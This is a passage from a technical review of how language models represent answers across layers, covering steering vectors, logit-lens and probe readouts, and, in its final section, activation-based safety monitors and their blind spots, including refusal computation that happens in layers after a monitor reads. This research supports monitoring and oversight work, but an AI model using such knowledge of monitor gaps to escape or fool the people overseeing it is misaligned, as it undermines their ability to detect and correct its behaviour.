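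There are two ways to push the answer from May to June. The first makes the starting month look like April. At layer $\ell$, the steering vector is a difference between two averages, each over the twelve prompts with that starting month:

$$V_\ell^{\text{in}} = \overline{h_\ell(\text{“April”})} - \overline{h_\ell(\text{“March”})}.$$

Haim and McNamee add this vector to the state of the token "March". The second way targets the answer directly. It uses the state of the last token, "is", and groups the prompts by the month that the model predicts, whether or not that month is correct:

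$$V_\ell^{\text{out}} = \overline{h_\ell(\text{“is”})}_{\text{predicts June}} - \overline{h_\ell(\text{“is”})}_{\text{predicts May}}.$$

They add this vector to the state of "is". In both cases, the effect is the change in June's logit lead over May. If May leads by 3 before the edit and June leads by 1 after it, the effect is 4. An effect of 2 would leave May ahead by 1, so a positive effect doesn't always change the answer.

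### Where the switch happens

In all three models, changing the starting month works in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and changing the predicted month works in the last third. Changing the interval, for example from "Two" to "Three", also works only in the earlier layers, so the early effect doesn't depend on the edited token and the answer both being months.

The set-up guarantees part of this pattern. At the embedding, "is" has the same vector in every prompt, so the output vector is zero. After the last layer, an edit to "March" can't affect the prediction, because no attention step follows to use it. The experiment shows where one effect gives way to the other and how abruptly, which the set-up does not determine.

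In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, an independent study, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a slightly earlier switch in Llama-3.1-8B. They replaced whole states with states from other prompts. On weekday questions, replacing the starting day's state stopped changing the answer after about layer 17 of 32, and the answer appeared at the last token from about layer 18.

Feucht and colleagues also found that attention copies the interval and the starting month to the last token, where the MLP in layer 18 adds them as ordinary numbers. For six months after August, the sum is 14, which later layers convert to February. When they moved the relevant part of the state from a month question into a plain addition problem, the model output the sum or the sum plus 100 in over 60% of cases, and never a month.

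Of the twelve prompts whose correct answer is May, four have a sum of 5 and eight have a sum of 17. Around layer 18, the average over these prompts in the output vector therefore mixes two different numbers, and only later layers convert both to May. That may be why the output vectors take over a few layers after the answer first appears, although the studies' different question wording may also contribute.

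### No late collapse in the full stops

The participation ratios come from Wikipedia text instead of the month prompts. Haim and McNamee used sets of 1,000 sequences, either 15 tokens or 500 to 600 tokens long, all ending in a full stop.

For the final full stops, the participation ratio rises and then falls in the early layers, then stays stable with no collapse near the output. For the varied tokens fourth from the end, the curves are broader and often have several peaks.

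Shuffling the words while keeping the final full stop tended to lower the ratio for both kinds of token, so coherent text seems to spread the states over more directions. The curves for untrained models had different shapes, which means the architecture alone doesn't produce the pattern.

The main plots show the ratio for ordered text minus the ratio for shuffled text. A flat line means the gap between the two is constant, but both ratios could still be falling by the same amount. The method description also includes no step for subtracting the mean state, and a component that all full stops share would keep an uncentred ratio low at every layer.

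The ratio for full stops hardly changes around the depth where the month task switches from input to prediction, but a layer can rearrange which texts lie close together without changing the ratio.

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, found a similar early rise and plateau in a larger test. They measured effective rank on 16 million tokens of web pages, code, papers and other text, in eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Effective rank rose over roughly the first fifth of the layers and then stabilised in all models except Qwen2.5-1.5B, where it dipped slightly.

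In roughly the last fifth of the layers, the updates to the state became lower-rank in seven of the eight models, while growing up to tenfold in length. Large updates along a few directions could eventually lower the rank of the state. The paper calls this a phase of concentration, but the drop in rank it describes is in the updates rather than the state.

### Angles follow predictions

Two states can differ in direction, in length or in both. If their lengths are $r$ and $s$ and the angle between them is $\theta$, the distance between them satisfies

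$$\|x-y\|^2 = r^2+s^2-2rs\cos\theta.$$

The final normalisation removes length, so two final states that point the same way give identical predictions, even if their lengths are 10 and 30 and they are 20 apart. Two final states of length 10 at an angle of 60° are only 10 apart but may give different predictions.

Haim and McNamee tested which kind of difference matters at each layer. For every pair of Wikipedia tokens, they computed the distance, the angle and the difference between the model's two next-token distributions, $p$ and $q$. They measured that difference with the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence,

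$$D(p,q)=\sum_v (p_v-q_v)\log\frac{p_v}{q_v},$$

which is zero when the predictions are identical. They then calculated how well the ranking of pairs by angle or distance matched their ranking by $D$.

For full stops, the correlations of angle and distance with the predictions both rose gradually with depth. For the varied tokens, the correlation with angle was about zero in the early layers and became positive around the depth where output vectors start to work in the month task. The correlation with distance was negative or close to zero, and in the late layers of all three models it rose from negative towards zero. Shuffled text gave no consistent relation between angles and predictions.

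Haim and McNamee conclude that late layers use a two-part code, in which angles between states reflect how similar the predictions are, while lengths carry information about the token and its context that doesn't determine the prediction. They infer the role of lengths from the mismatch between angles and distances, and didn't test what the lengths encode. At the final layer, the relation between angles and predictions is a consequence of the normalisation. Its presence through much of the last third of the layers is more informative.

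They suggest that length might work like a temperature, making predictions more or less confident. But their formula for the output leaves out the final normalisation, which removes the effect of length, so this can't be true of the final state in these models. In earlier layers, length does affect how far later updates can turn a state. A perpendicular update of length 5 turns a state of length 10 by 27°, but a state of length 20 by only 14°.

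### Changing only direction or only length

Haim and McNamee returned to the month prompts to test the code causally. In the direction-only edit, they gave a token the target group's average direction and kept its original length. This strongly shifted the answer when applied to the last token in the last third of the layers, but had little effect at any layer when applied to the starting month or the interval. In the length-only edit, they rescaled a token to the target group's average length, which had no effect beyond noise.

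The result for length is weak evidence, because the state of "is" may be about as long when the model predicts May as when it predicts June. If so, the rescaling would have changed almost nothing.

The failure of the direction edit on input tokens is harder to explain. Every attention and MLP step in these models reads a normalised state, so giving a "March" token the average direction of "April" should make the next layer process it much like "April". Feucht and colleagues did change Llama's answer when they replaced a starting day's whole state in the earlier layers. Averaging may have removed a necessary part of the state, but until someone explains the difference, it is too early to say that direction matters only in late layers.

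Comparing the two edits is fairer when they are the same size. Vardhan and Sai Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, moved states in layers 8 to 15 of the 24-layer Pythia-410M by a fixed distance, either turning them in a random direction or rescaling them. For a move of length 1, turning raised the next-token loss by 0.368 and rescaling raised it by 0.009. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) also reports that rotating part of the residual stream disrupts the output far more than shrinking it.

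Length still mattered for grammar. In a test of whether Pythia-410M prefers "The dogs run" to "The dogs runs", moving the states a distance of 5 by rescaling them lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 69.1%. Rotating them by the same distance lowered it only to 87.9%.

Pythia uses LayerNorm, whereas the three models in the month experiment use RMSNorm. When Vardhan and Sai Teja tested TinyLlama, which also uses RMSNorm, the result for loss reversed, and small changes in length did about five times as much damage as changes in direction of equal size. This shows that length can matter a great deal in an RMSNorm model, but it doesn't directly contradict the output edits, because these were not late-layer tests of answers like "May".

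### How each readout responds to length

If late layers use such a code, a difference between two states can affect one readout but not another. For example, two final states before normalisation might point the same way but have lengths 10 and 30.

| Readout | Length 10 | Length 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on raw states, $w\cdot h-1$, with $w\cdot h = 0.05$ per unit of length | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| The same probe after scaling states to length 20 | 0 | 0 |
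| Turn caused by a perpendicular steering vector of length 10 | 45° | 18° |
| Logits | Identical | Identical |

The raw probe puts the two states on opposite sides of its threshold, although they give the same prediction. Scaling the states to the same length first prevents this and may reduce accuracy only slightly. In Pythia, a probe for parts of speech scored 82.3% on full states, 81.6% on directions alone and 29.7% on lengths alone, where chance was 16.7%. A probe for a property encoded mainly in length would lose much more accuracy.

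*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) stresses that adding a steering vector changes direction and length together. If a state of length $r$ has cosine $c$ with the steering direction, adding a vector of length $a$ changes the cosine to

$$c'=\frac{rc+a}{\sqrt{r^2+2rca+a^2}},$$

which depends on the ratio $a/r$ and the starting angle. Real states can be very long. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the last states before normalisation had an average length of about 1,640. Adding a vector of length 500 gave an average cosine of 0.43 with the steering direction, and a vector of length 3,000 gave 0.90. The study's probes read the states after normalisation, so they had no access to the length that determined how strong a steering vector had to be.

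Reading and steering can also work at different layers for reasons unrelated to length. Feucht and colleagues trained probes to find the circle of months or weekdays. At the starting month's token, the probes found the circle across the layers, including late ones where replacing that token's state no longer changed the answer. At the last token, they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although edits could change the answer starting at layer 18. A monitor built on these probes would still detect the starting month after the model had finished using it, but would miss the upcoming answer for several layers.

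### Twelve answers and open text

Haim and McNamee repeated the edits with days of the week and hours on a clock. The switch came at nearly the same depth, within 2.5% of the number of layers, or less than one layer in a 32-layer model. This is weaker support than three separate tasks would normally give, because months, weekdays and 24-hour times all rely on the same small set of neurons in layer 18 of Llama, so the switch should come at the same depth in each. Feucht and colleagues caution that other models may work differently.

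The month task is also unusually favourable to steering vectors. Every question uses the same template, the answer is always the next token, and the researchers know all twelve possible answers. The vectors are differences between twelve averages, so they span at most eleven dimensions, even if the model's states use many more on ordinary text. Haim and McNamee also tested the vectors on the same prompts they had used to make them, so the results don't show how well the vectors would work on a rephrased question.

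The Wikipedia correlations and Lombardo and colleagues' comparison of the logit lens with the tuned lens cover a much wider range of predictions, but neither involves edits. By the middle phase, the tuned lens's top token matched the model's final choice about 56% of the time, compared with 3% to 10% for the plain logit lens. The logit lens reached 30% to 50% in roughly the last fifth of the layers. So on ordinary text too, much of the information about the next token is present before it lies along the directions that the unembedding reads.

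In their models, this last phase takes up nearly the same number of layers at any depth. The three models in the month experiment have 28 or 32 layers, which are too close in depth to tell whether the switch to prediction comes at a fixed fraction of the depth or a fixed distance from the end. In an 80-layer model, the switch would come at about layer 53 in the first case and about layer 69 in the second.

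## Steering 24 concepts in five models: where an added vector takes effect

The month experiment used one kind of question with twelve possible answers. Billa tested steering on a much wider range of concepts, from opposites to continents, and looked for a measurement that predicts whether a steering vector will work and at which layer. The logit lens was a good predictor, and the layers it predicted were close to the output, where a late collapse should do the most damage.

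### Three measurements at each layer

Each of Billa's tasks is a set of prompts whose correct answer is a single token. The first measurement is the accuracy of the logit lens at layer $\ell$, meaning the share of the $N$ prompts for which the lens ranks the correct token $t_i$ above every other token:

$$A_{\text{lin}}(\ell)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb 1\Big[\arg\max_v\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell^{(i)})\big)_v=t_i\Big].$$

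Gemma-2-2B, the main model in the study, has about 256,000 tokens to choose from, so guessing would score practically zero.

The second measurement is the gap between this accuracy and that of a non-linear probe. The probe is a small network $f_\theta$ that adds a correction to the state before the unembedding is applied, so $h_\ell+f_\theta(h_\ell)$ replaces $h_\ell$ in the formula. Billa takes a large gap as a sign that the layer contains the answer in a form the unembedding can't use yet.

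The third is sensitivity to random perturbations. Billa moves the state by a distance $\alpha$, equal to 1% of its length, in ten random directions $\epsilon_k$ and averages the change in the logits per unit of distance:

$$\lambda(\ell)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\frac{\|F(h_\ell+\alpha\epsilon_k)-F(h_\ell)\|}{\alpha},$$

where $F$ stands for all the computation from layer $\ell$ to the logits. High sensitivity went with weak steering. However, states get longer with depth, so a step of fixed length turns a late state less than an early one. Sensitivity can therefore fall even if the computation doesn't become more stable.

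### Late emergence in Gemma

Gemma's layers run from 0 to 25. In all five of Billa's main tasks, logit-lens accuracy is zero in layers 0 to 15 and rises steeply between layers 18 and 24. It peaks just before the last layer in every task except geography.

| Task | Example | Model's own accuracy | Best logit-lens accuracy | Best non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," | 78% | 71% (layer 24) | 95% |
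| Arithmetic | "2 + 5 =" | 66% | 69% (layer 23) | 90% |
| Word forms | "The opposite of hot is" | 62% | 51% (layer 24) | 65% |
| Analogy | "hot is to cold as big is to" | 72% | 45% (layer 24) | 63% |
| Geography | "Paris is the capital of" | 60% | 28% (layer 25) | 100% |

The drop at the last layer is probably an artefact. After that layer, the logit lens does the same computation the model uses to produce its output, so their accuracy should be equal. If it were, only arithmetic would still peak before the last layer. The tuned lens removed a similar drop in Qwen but not in Gemma, so Billa suggests that Gemma's last layer represents answers differently. But a different representation couldn't make the lens disagree with the output the model computes from the same state. A more likely cause is that the software library had already normalised the last state and the lens normalised it again.

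*Refit the Probe* warns against a related mistake in Pythia, which is to read the library's last entry and then edit the last layer's output as if they were the same vector. This mismatch could also explain why steering on geography at layer 25 had only 0.1% of the effect it had at the best layer.

The gap between the lens and the non-linear probe is also hard to interpret because, unlike the lens, the probe is non-linear and Billa trained it on the task. On geography, the probe gets every prompt right although the model gets only 60% right, so it must have learned some answers in training. Comparing the probe with a trained linear correction would show how much of the gap is due to non-linearity.

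### Late layers steer single-token facts

For each task, Billa chose one answer, such as "November" or "Spanish", added its difference-of-means vector to prompts with other answers, and measured the increase in the chosen token's probability. At the middle layer, 13, the increase was at most 0.006 in any task. At the best layer, which was 22, 23 or 24, it ranged from 0.08 to 0.35.

The same contrast appeared in generated text. Adding a London-to-Paris vector at layer 22 made Gemma place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris", but adding it at layer 13 left the text unchanged. In the 16-layer OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, steering worked at layer 13 but not at layer 8.

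To compare concepts fairly, Billa wrote 25 sets of questions with two answers each, such as Europe or Asia, and tested 24 of them in Gemma and 23 in each of four other models from the Pythia, Qwen and Llama families. A concept's peak logit-lens accuracy predicted its largest steering effect with a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91. In Gemma, the continent questions had a peak accuracy of 0.41 and an effect of 0.20, while "heavy or light" scored below 0.01 on both.

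Concepts that score near zero on both measures contribute much of that correlation. Among concepts with a peak accuracy above 0.1, the correlation is still 0.84 to 0.93 in the two Qwen models and Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.50 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.52 in Gemma. Those last two values are based on nine and twelve concepts and could be due to chance.

In Gemma, choosing a layer with the lens is little better than always steering at layer 24, the second-to-last. Once Billa excluded the last layer, steering where the lens was most accurate gave practically the best possible effect in all five tasks. Steering at layer 24 gave at least 92% of the best possible effect in four tasks and 79% in geography.

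### Why a trained probe picks the wrong layer

Billa also trained a logistic regression probe on each layer's states. Its accuracy exceeded 93% at every layer, including layer 0, where steering had no effect. Steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate raised the probability of "November" by 0.004, compared with 0.35 at the best layer for steering. The gap was smaller for geography (0.034 against 0.084) and smallest for arithmetic (0.113 against 0.130).

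One reason is that a probe can use any clue to the answer. Every prompt whose next month is "November" ends with "October", so a probe can classify these prompts just by detecting "October". The state can contain that clue long before the model has computed the next month, and strengthening the clue at the last token may not change the prediction.

The accuracy figures are also less impressive than they look. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts have the answer "November". If the probe separated these from the rest, as the steering vector does, always answering "not November" would score 98%. The same strategy would score 90% on geography and 88% on arithmetic. When accuracy is high at every layer, tiny differences decide which layer counts as best. *Refit the Probe* reports the same problem in small models, where accuracy reached 100% at several consecutive layers.

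### How a late vector reaches the output

A vector $d$ added after the last layer acts only through the final normalisation and the unembedding. If $C(h)$ denotes the logits computed from a state $h$, then with RMSNorm

$$C(h+d)=\frac{\|h\|\,C(h)+\|d\|\,C(d)}{\|h+d\|}.$$

The new logits are a mixture of the old logits and those the added vector would produce alone, weighted by length. Billa's approximation, $C(h+d)\approx C(h)+C(d)$, leaves out these weights.

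The weights on $C(h)$ and $C(d)$ can determine the answer. Suppose the target token trails by 3 logits in $C(h)$ and leads by 10 in $C(d)$, and the vector is perpendicular to the state. If the vector is half as long as the state, the target leads by 1.8 logits after steering. If the state is four times its original length and the vector is unchanged, the target trails by 1.7.

The unembedding explains one of the exceptions in Billa's data. The even-or-odd questions had a moderate peak accuracy of 0.27 but an effect of only 0.006. When Billa projected the steering vector for these questions through the unembedding, the target token ranked below 13,000th.

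The earlier a vector is added, the more layers it passes through before the output, and those layers can transform or cancel it. In *Stories in Space* (2026), a vector added at a single layer faded within a few layers and left the model's behaviour unchanged, but steering over a range of layers did affect the output.

When a vector is added at a late layer, the model has fewer layers left to turn it into anything more complex than a preference for certain tokens. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) examined steering vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning and found that the last-layer vectors mostly raised the probability of one opening word, "To" in a Qwen model and "Step" in a Llama model. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), a trained vector at layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B was closest to linking words such as "because" and "therefore", and one at layer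 17 was closest to words about checking results.

### What else could produce the correlation

Billa's predictor and outcome both depend on the same unembedding matrix. If the logit lens ranks "Paris" first for most Paris prompts at layer 22, the average of their states already favours "Paris", and the vector built from that average usually does too. With three layers left, adding that vector should raise the probability of "Paris" unless those layers undo it. The result is good evidence that late layers preserve directions the unembedding reads. It doesn't show whether they preserve other directions, which a monitor for an unrelated property would need.

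The shared matrix can't be the whole explanation, because logit-lens accuracy in Gemma also predicted steering effects in Llama-3.1-8B, which has a different unembedding matrix. The correlation was 0.88, nearly as high as the 0.91 for Llama's own logit-lens accuracy. A simpler possibility is that lens accuracy and steering effects both depend on which questions language models can answer. The lens was right 47% to 95% of the time, depending on the task, on prompts that Gemma answered correctly, but at most 17% of the time on the others. The model's accuracy in answering the prompts might predict steering effects just as well as lens accuracy does.

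Billa added the vectors without rescaling them, so their lengths also differ greatly between concepts. In Gemma, the continent vector has a length of 112, the even-or-odd vector 14 and the natural-or-artificial vector 2.4. Across the ten concepts and tasks for which Billa lists lengths, the steering effect has a rank correlation of 0.68 with vector length and 0.55 with logit-lens accuracy. Ten cases are too few to say which predicts the steering effect better, but a fair comparison of concepts would give every vector the same length relative to the state.

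### Behaviours that no single token expresses

Steering works best at earlier layers for sycophancy, honesty and refusal than for Billa's facts. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested every layer of four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven behaviours. Each question had one answer that showed the behaviour and one that didn't. The best layers were 11 to 16 of 32 in Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, and 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5.

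Raj's outcome is also a single token, the letter of the chosen answer, so the number of tokens can't explain the difference. The difference arises because the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour changes from question to question. As Hundia, Goyal and colleagues point out in *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), these question sets put that answer under A as often as under B. A vector added after the last layer can only favour the same letter on every question. If it moves an undecided model to 70% for A, sycophantic answers rise to 70% on half the questions and fall to 30% on the other half, for an average of 50%. A middle-layer vector can favour the sycophantic option because later layers still have to match that option to its letter.

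*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested vectors that tell a model which task to perform, such as naming a country's capital, without specifying the answer. Earlier work had found that such vectors work in early and middle layers. Across up to 36 models, the best layer varied widely, and some models did not respond at any layer. The baseline was the accuracy a model reaches when given five worked examples. Even with the best layer and strength, one of the two methods reached 90% of that accuracy in only 52% of model-task combinations, and the other did so in 35%.

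For free text, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested steering at each of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B. They instructed the model to hide a mistake or to be dismissive, then steered it towards honesty or compassion. Steering worked best at layer 26 for honesty and layer 29 for compassion, and worked poorly at very early and very late layers. The honest and dishonest states remained well separated at layers 48 and 64, so the poor results at late layers don't mean that the distinction had disappeared.

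| Study | What the vector should change | Outcome | Best layers as a share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billa, Gemma-2-2B | One particular next token | That token's probability | 88% to 96% |
| Raj, Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral | Seven behaviours | Choice between two answers | 35% to 52% |
| Raj, Qwen2.5 | Seven behaviours | Choice between two answers | 63% to 70% |
| Herbster and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B | Honesty or compassion | Rated free text | 33% to 37% |

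Later tokens also have to pick up the change through attention. Herbster and colleagues raised honesty from 24 to 75 on a 100-point scale by adding a vector to every token, including the prompt. When they added it only to the tokens the model generated, honesty reached 38. If the prompt is edited in a late layer, few attention layers remain that could use the change. *Line of Sight* (2025) found the same limit in a vision-language model, where vectors added to the image's tokens lost their effect in later layers. Setting those tokens' states to zero after layer 12 hardly affected the coherence of the model's answers.

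Because the logit lens needs a known target token, it can't choose a layer for sycophancy. Hundia and colleagues instead measure how far apart the two groups of training states lie along the steering direction:

$$d'=\frac{|\bar\kappa_+-\bar\kappa_-|}{\sqrt{(s_+^2+s_-^2)/2}},$$

where $\bar\kappa_+$ and $\bar\kappa_-$ are the groups' average positions along that direction and $s_+$ and $s_-$ their standard deviations. Unlike a probe's accuracy, $d'$ keeps rising after the groups stop overlapping. In three models and five behaviours, steering at the layer with the highest $d'$ gave a median of 83% of the best possible improvement on multiple-choice questions.

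On free text, that share was 89% when the vector was averaged over all response tokens, but 33% when it came from the last one. The sweep covered only layers 10 to 31, so it left out the last ten layers of the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B. In *TopoSteer*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) score each layer by how widely the differences between paired examples spread, and reject separability as a criterion.

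A vector that works on multiple-choice questions may still fail in free text. Raj had a language model rate 24 answers per behaviour, model and setting on a scale from 0 to 4. Sycophancy scored 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. Refusal scored 2.25, 2.62 and 2.51 in the same order, so positive steering did not increase it. Hallucination rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 with either negative or positive steering.

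### Vector size relative to the state

Because states get longer with depth, Raj measures a vector's strength relative to them:

$$\eta=\frac{|\alpha|\,m_\ell}{r_\ell},$$

where $\alpha$ is the steering coefficient, $m_\ell$ the length of the vector at layer $\ell$ before multiplication by $\alpha$, and $r_\ell$ the average length of the states there. If a state of length 100 needs a vector of length 20, a state of length 400 needs one of length 80 to keep $\eta$ at 0.2.

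A sweep that uses the same coefficient at every layer, as Raj's layer scan does, can therefore confuse the effect of depth with the effect of strength. In a separate experiment, Raj fixed the relative strength $\eta$ at 0.2 and measured how much steering one behaviour changed the others. The average change was 0.036 at 42% of the depth and between 0.006 and 0.016 at six other depths from 25% to 75%. The middle layers thus had more influence even at equal relative strength. The experiment didn't include the last quarter of the layers, and it measured side effects instead of the intended change.

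One can enlarge a vector to compensate for longer states, but across 56 of Raj's settings, a higher $\eta$ was associated with worse next-token prediction on ordinary text (rank correlation 0.82).

### Readable layers and influential layers

The layer where a probe works best can also differ from the layer where removing the probe's direction lowers the model's accuracy most. *Refit the Probe* trained three small pretrained models to track how deeply brackets are nested. It fitted a probe at each layer, removed the component of the state along the probe's direction, and measured how much accuracy fell.

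| Model | Layers | Best layer for the probe | Layer with the largest drop | Drop in accuracy (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0–11 | 11 | 7 | 30 ± 19 points |
| Pythia-410M | 0–23 | 22 | 9 | 21 ± 23 points |
| Mamba-130M | 0–23 | 23 | 19 | 46 ± 20 points |

In all three models, bracket depth was easiest to read at or next to the last layer, so there was no late loss of linear readability on this task. In Mamba, removing the direction at that layer caused a drop of less than one point. The drops varied so much between the four training runs that the exact layers are uncertain, especially in Pythia-410M.

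A small drop doesn't prove that the model no longer needs the information. Suppose a state stores the same yes-or-no value in two coordinates, and a probe uses the first while the model uses the second. Deleting the first coordinate ruins the probe but not the model, and a new probe can read the value from the second. In every case that *Refit the Probe* checked, a new probe recovered the original accuracy after the deletion.

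When Pythia-160M had to track whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones, deleting a single probe direction lowered its accuracy by at most 3.6 points on average at any layer. But deleting up to 256 directions, each found by a new probe, eliminated 71% of its accuracy above chance, while deleting 256 random directions eliminated 2%.

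## Safety monitors: which layers they read and what they miss

A monitor has more layers to choose from than a steering method, because it can read a property in layers where the model no longer uses it. However, it also has to work on text unlike its training data and raise few false alarms. The monitors below mostly read layers between 40% and 75% of the way through a model.

Some researchers use fixed layers. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, use layer 48 of 64 in Qwen2.5-32B to detect harmful responses, and don't explain that choice when they describe their probes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, uses the same six layers in two models of different depth.

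Other studies search for the best layer. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that a model's answer to a math problem would be wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) looked for signs of an error in an earlier step of the conversation.

| Study | Model | Layers read | Share of depth | Basis for the choice |
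|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | 48 of 64 | 75% | None given |
| Subhnil and colleagues | Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B | 23 and 24 of 36 | 64% to 67% | Best AUROC in the middle of a solution |
| Goel and colleagues | Five Qwen and Llama variants | 11 of 28 to 23 of 36 | 39% to 64% | Best cross-validated AUROC at the last token |
| Duan | Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B | 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 | 14% to 92% | Fixed grid |

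A search for the best layer can return a precise number even when layers have almost the same accuracy. In Goel and colleagues' tests, the best last-token probes had AUROCs of 0.985 to 0.994, and the best layer in Qwen2.5-3B changed from 22 to 26 in a second run. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best last-token probe was at layer 15 of 32, but averaging over all tokens gave a higher score, 0.997, at layer 31. Detection accuracy therefore doesn't have to fall near the output, although an average over all tokens includes the tokens of the error.

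Goel and colleagues also suggest that the best layer moves deeper as models get larger, from 39% of the depth in Llama-3.2-3B to 64% in Qwen3-4B. Their other models don't fit this pattern, with the best layer at 61% in Qwen2.5-3B and 47% in the much larger Llama-3.1-8B.

Knowing which layer works in one model helps little in choosing a layer for another. In *SKIN-DEEP*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared harmful requests with harmless instructions in 21 chat models, using different subsets for different tests. In the four main models, the requests were arranged similarly relative to one another, but the separation between harmful and harmless ones peaked at different depths.

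### Reasoning failures and the plateau around layer 23

Subhnil and colleagues split each solution into steps of at least 400 tokens. They trained a small transformer to use the hidden states of the steps so far to predict whether the final answer would be correct. This probe can combine information from several steps in non-linear ways, so its results are not direct evidence about linear readouts.

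The layer was chosen by scoring the probe on the middle steps and comparing only problems of similar difficulty. Early steps mainly reveal how hard a problem is, and the last step reveals which answer the model has settled on. In both models, AUROC formed a broad plateau in the upper middle layers and peaked at layer 23 of 36, or 64% of the depth. The peak was 0.73 in the 4-billion-parameter model (95% interval 0.71 to 0.74) and 0.71 in the 8-billion-parameter model (0.69 to 0.73).

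The intervals for most neighbouring layers overlap with the peak's, so the result identifies a region around layer 23 rather than a single layer. Predictive V-information, which estimates how much a given class of predictors can learn about the label, peaked at layer 28 in the smaller model and layer 18 in the larger one. The plateau implies lower scores near the output, but Subhnil and colleagues show the last layers only in a plot. If late layers represent the chosen answer most clearly, leaving out the last step may also have lowered their scores.

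At the last step, AUROC rose to 0.81 in both models. A classifier using only text features, such as the number of sentences and the frequency of backtracking, scored 0.78 and 0.77. The hidden states added less than four points to AUROC.

The probe had an AUROC of 0.81 but missed about 78% of the larger model's wrong solutions at a cut-off of 0.5. Much of this is due to the cut-off. Only 17% of that model's solutions were wrong, so before looking at the states, the odds that a solution is right are about 4.8 to 1. A calibrated probe puts the probability that a solution is right below 0.5 only if the states lower those odds by a factor of more than 4.8. A higher cut-off would flag more wrong solutions, but also more correct ones.

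The cut-off doesn't explain why the probe missed some kinds of failure more often than others. For points along each wrong solution, Subhnil and colleagues sampled 8 or 16 continuations and counted how many reached the right answer. If $V_t$ is the success rate from step $t$, the best chance still to come is

$$V_t^*=\max_{t'\ge t}V_{t'}.$$

They treat a solution as unrecoverable from the first step at which $V_t^*$ is 0.1 or less. This gives three kinds of failure.

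| Kind of failure | When the solution becomes unrecoverable | Missed, 4B model | Missed, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem beyond the model | Before the first step | 72% | 80% |
| Derailed solution | Partway through | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | Never | 49% | 47% |

In the larger model, the probe rated a derailed solution more likely to be correct than a near miss in 76% of pairs. This may be because a model that has settled on a wrong answer has states much like those of a model that has settled on a right one. A second probe, trained partly on the success rates of the sampled continuations, scored the derailed solution higher in only 40% of pairs. Both probes read the same layers but differed in labels and several training settings, so the original ordering came from the probe's design, not the choice of layers.

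Finding the step where a solution goes wrong was harder. In the smaller model, a probe trained to find that step came within two steps of it in 46.3% of cases, while a rule that used only the solution's length did so in 46.9%.

### Errors that stated confidence does not reveal

Goel and colleagues gave models arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced an earlier answer in the conversation with a wrong one. The replacement might be off by one, ten times too large or in the wrong unit. Linear probes distinguished these conversations from correct versions of the same problems with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model.

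The models' answers gave almost no sign of the error. Without extended reasoning, none of the four models tested hedged in any of its 258 responses. When asked for a confidence score, models mostly chose one of two extreme values, and high-confidence answers were wrong about as often as low-confidence ones. Measures based on the output probabilities, such as entropy, reached an AUROC of at most 0.69.

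This doesn't establish that the models had recognised a mistake. The last-token probes' AUROC was at chance at the embedding and rose by 0.38 to 0.41 after one layer. A single attention step can copy information about an unusual number to the last token without checking the arithmetic. Probes trained on four types of error detected the fifth with an AUROC above 0.91, so they probably don't rely on a separate surface cue for each type, but they may rely on a cue that several types share.

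The same probes couldn't predict which errors would lead to a wrong final answer (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). However, Goel and colleagues had trained them to detect errors in the conversation rather than predict later failures. The probes that Subhnil and colleagues trained on correctness did much better, although on different models and problems.

The failure test was also small. The reported percentages are consistent with 86 problems per condition, and the models solved only 23% to 31% of them without an inserted error. A problem counted as a failure only if the model solved the correct version and failed the altered one, so each model could have at most about 27 failures. With so few failures, an uninformative probe's AUROC would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.07 or more. The comparison group also included problems the model got wrong in both versions, which are not successful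 recoveries.

Goel and colleagues had three models rewrite the previous step whenever the probe raised an alarm. The alarm rate fell from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy didn't improve correspondingly. A probe can therefore detect a real error in the conversation without identifying what makes the final answer wrong.

### Can a model change course after the monitored layer?

A monitor that reads layer 23 computes its score before layers 24 to 35 have run. In *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, Swain and Dutta (2026) found that some of the computation behind refusals happens in these later layers. They searched for features that help a model refuse harmful requests, where a feature is a direction that a separate network learns from a layer's MLP. In Qwen3-8B, all 50 candidates were in layers 29 to 35, and 52% were in layer 35, the last one. Subhnil and colleagues read layers 23 and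 24 of the same model, so a refusal monitor at that depth would miss the output of all of these features.

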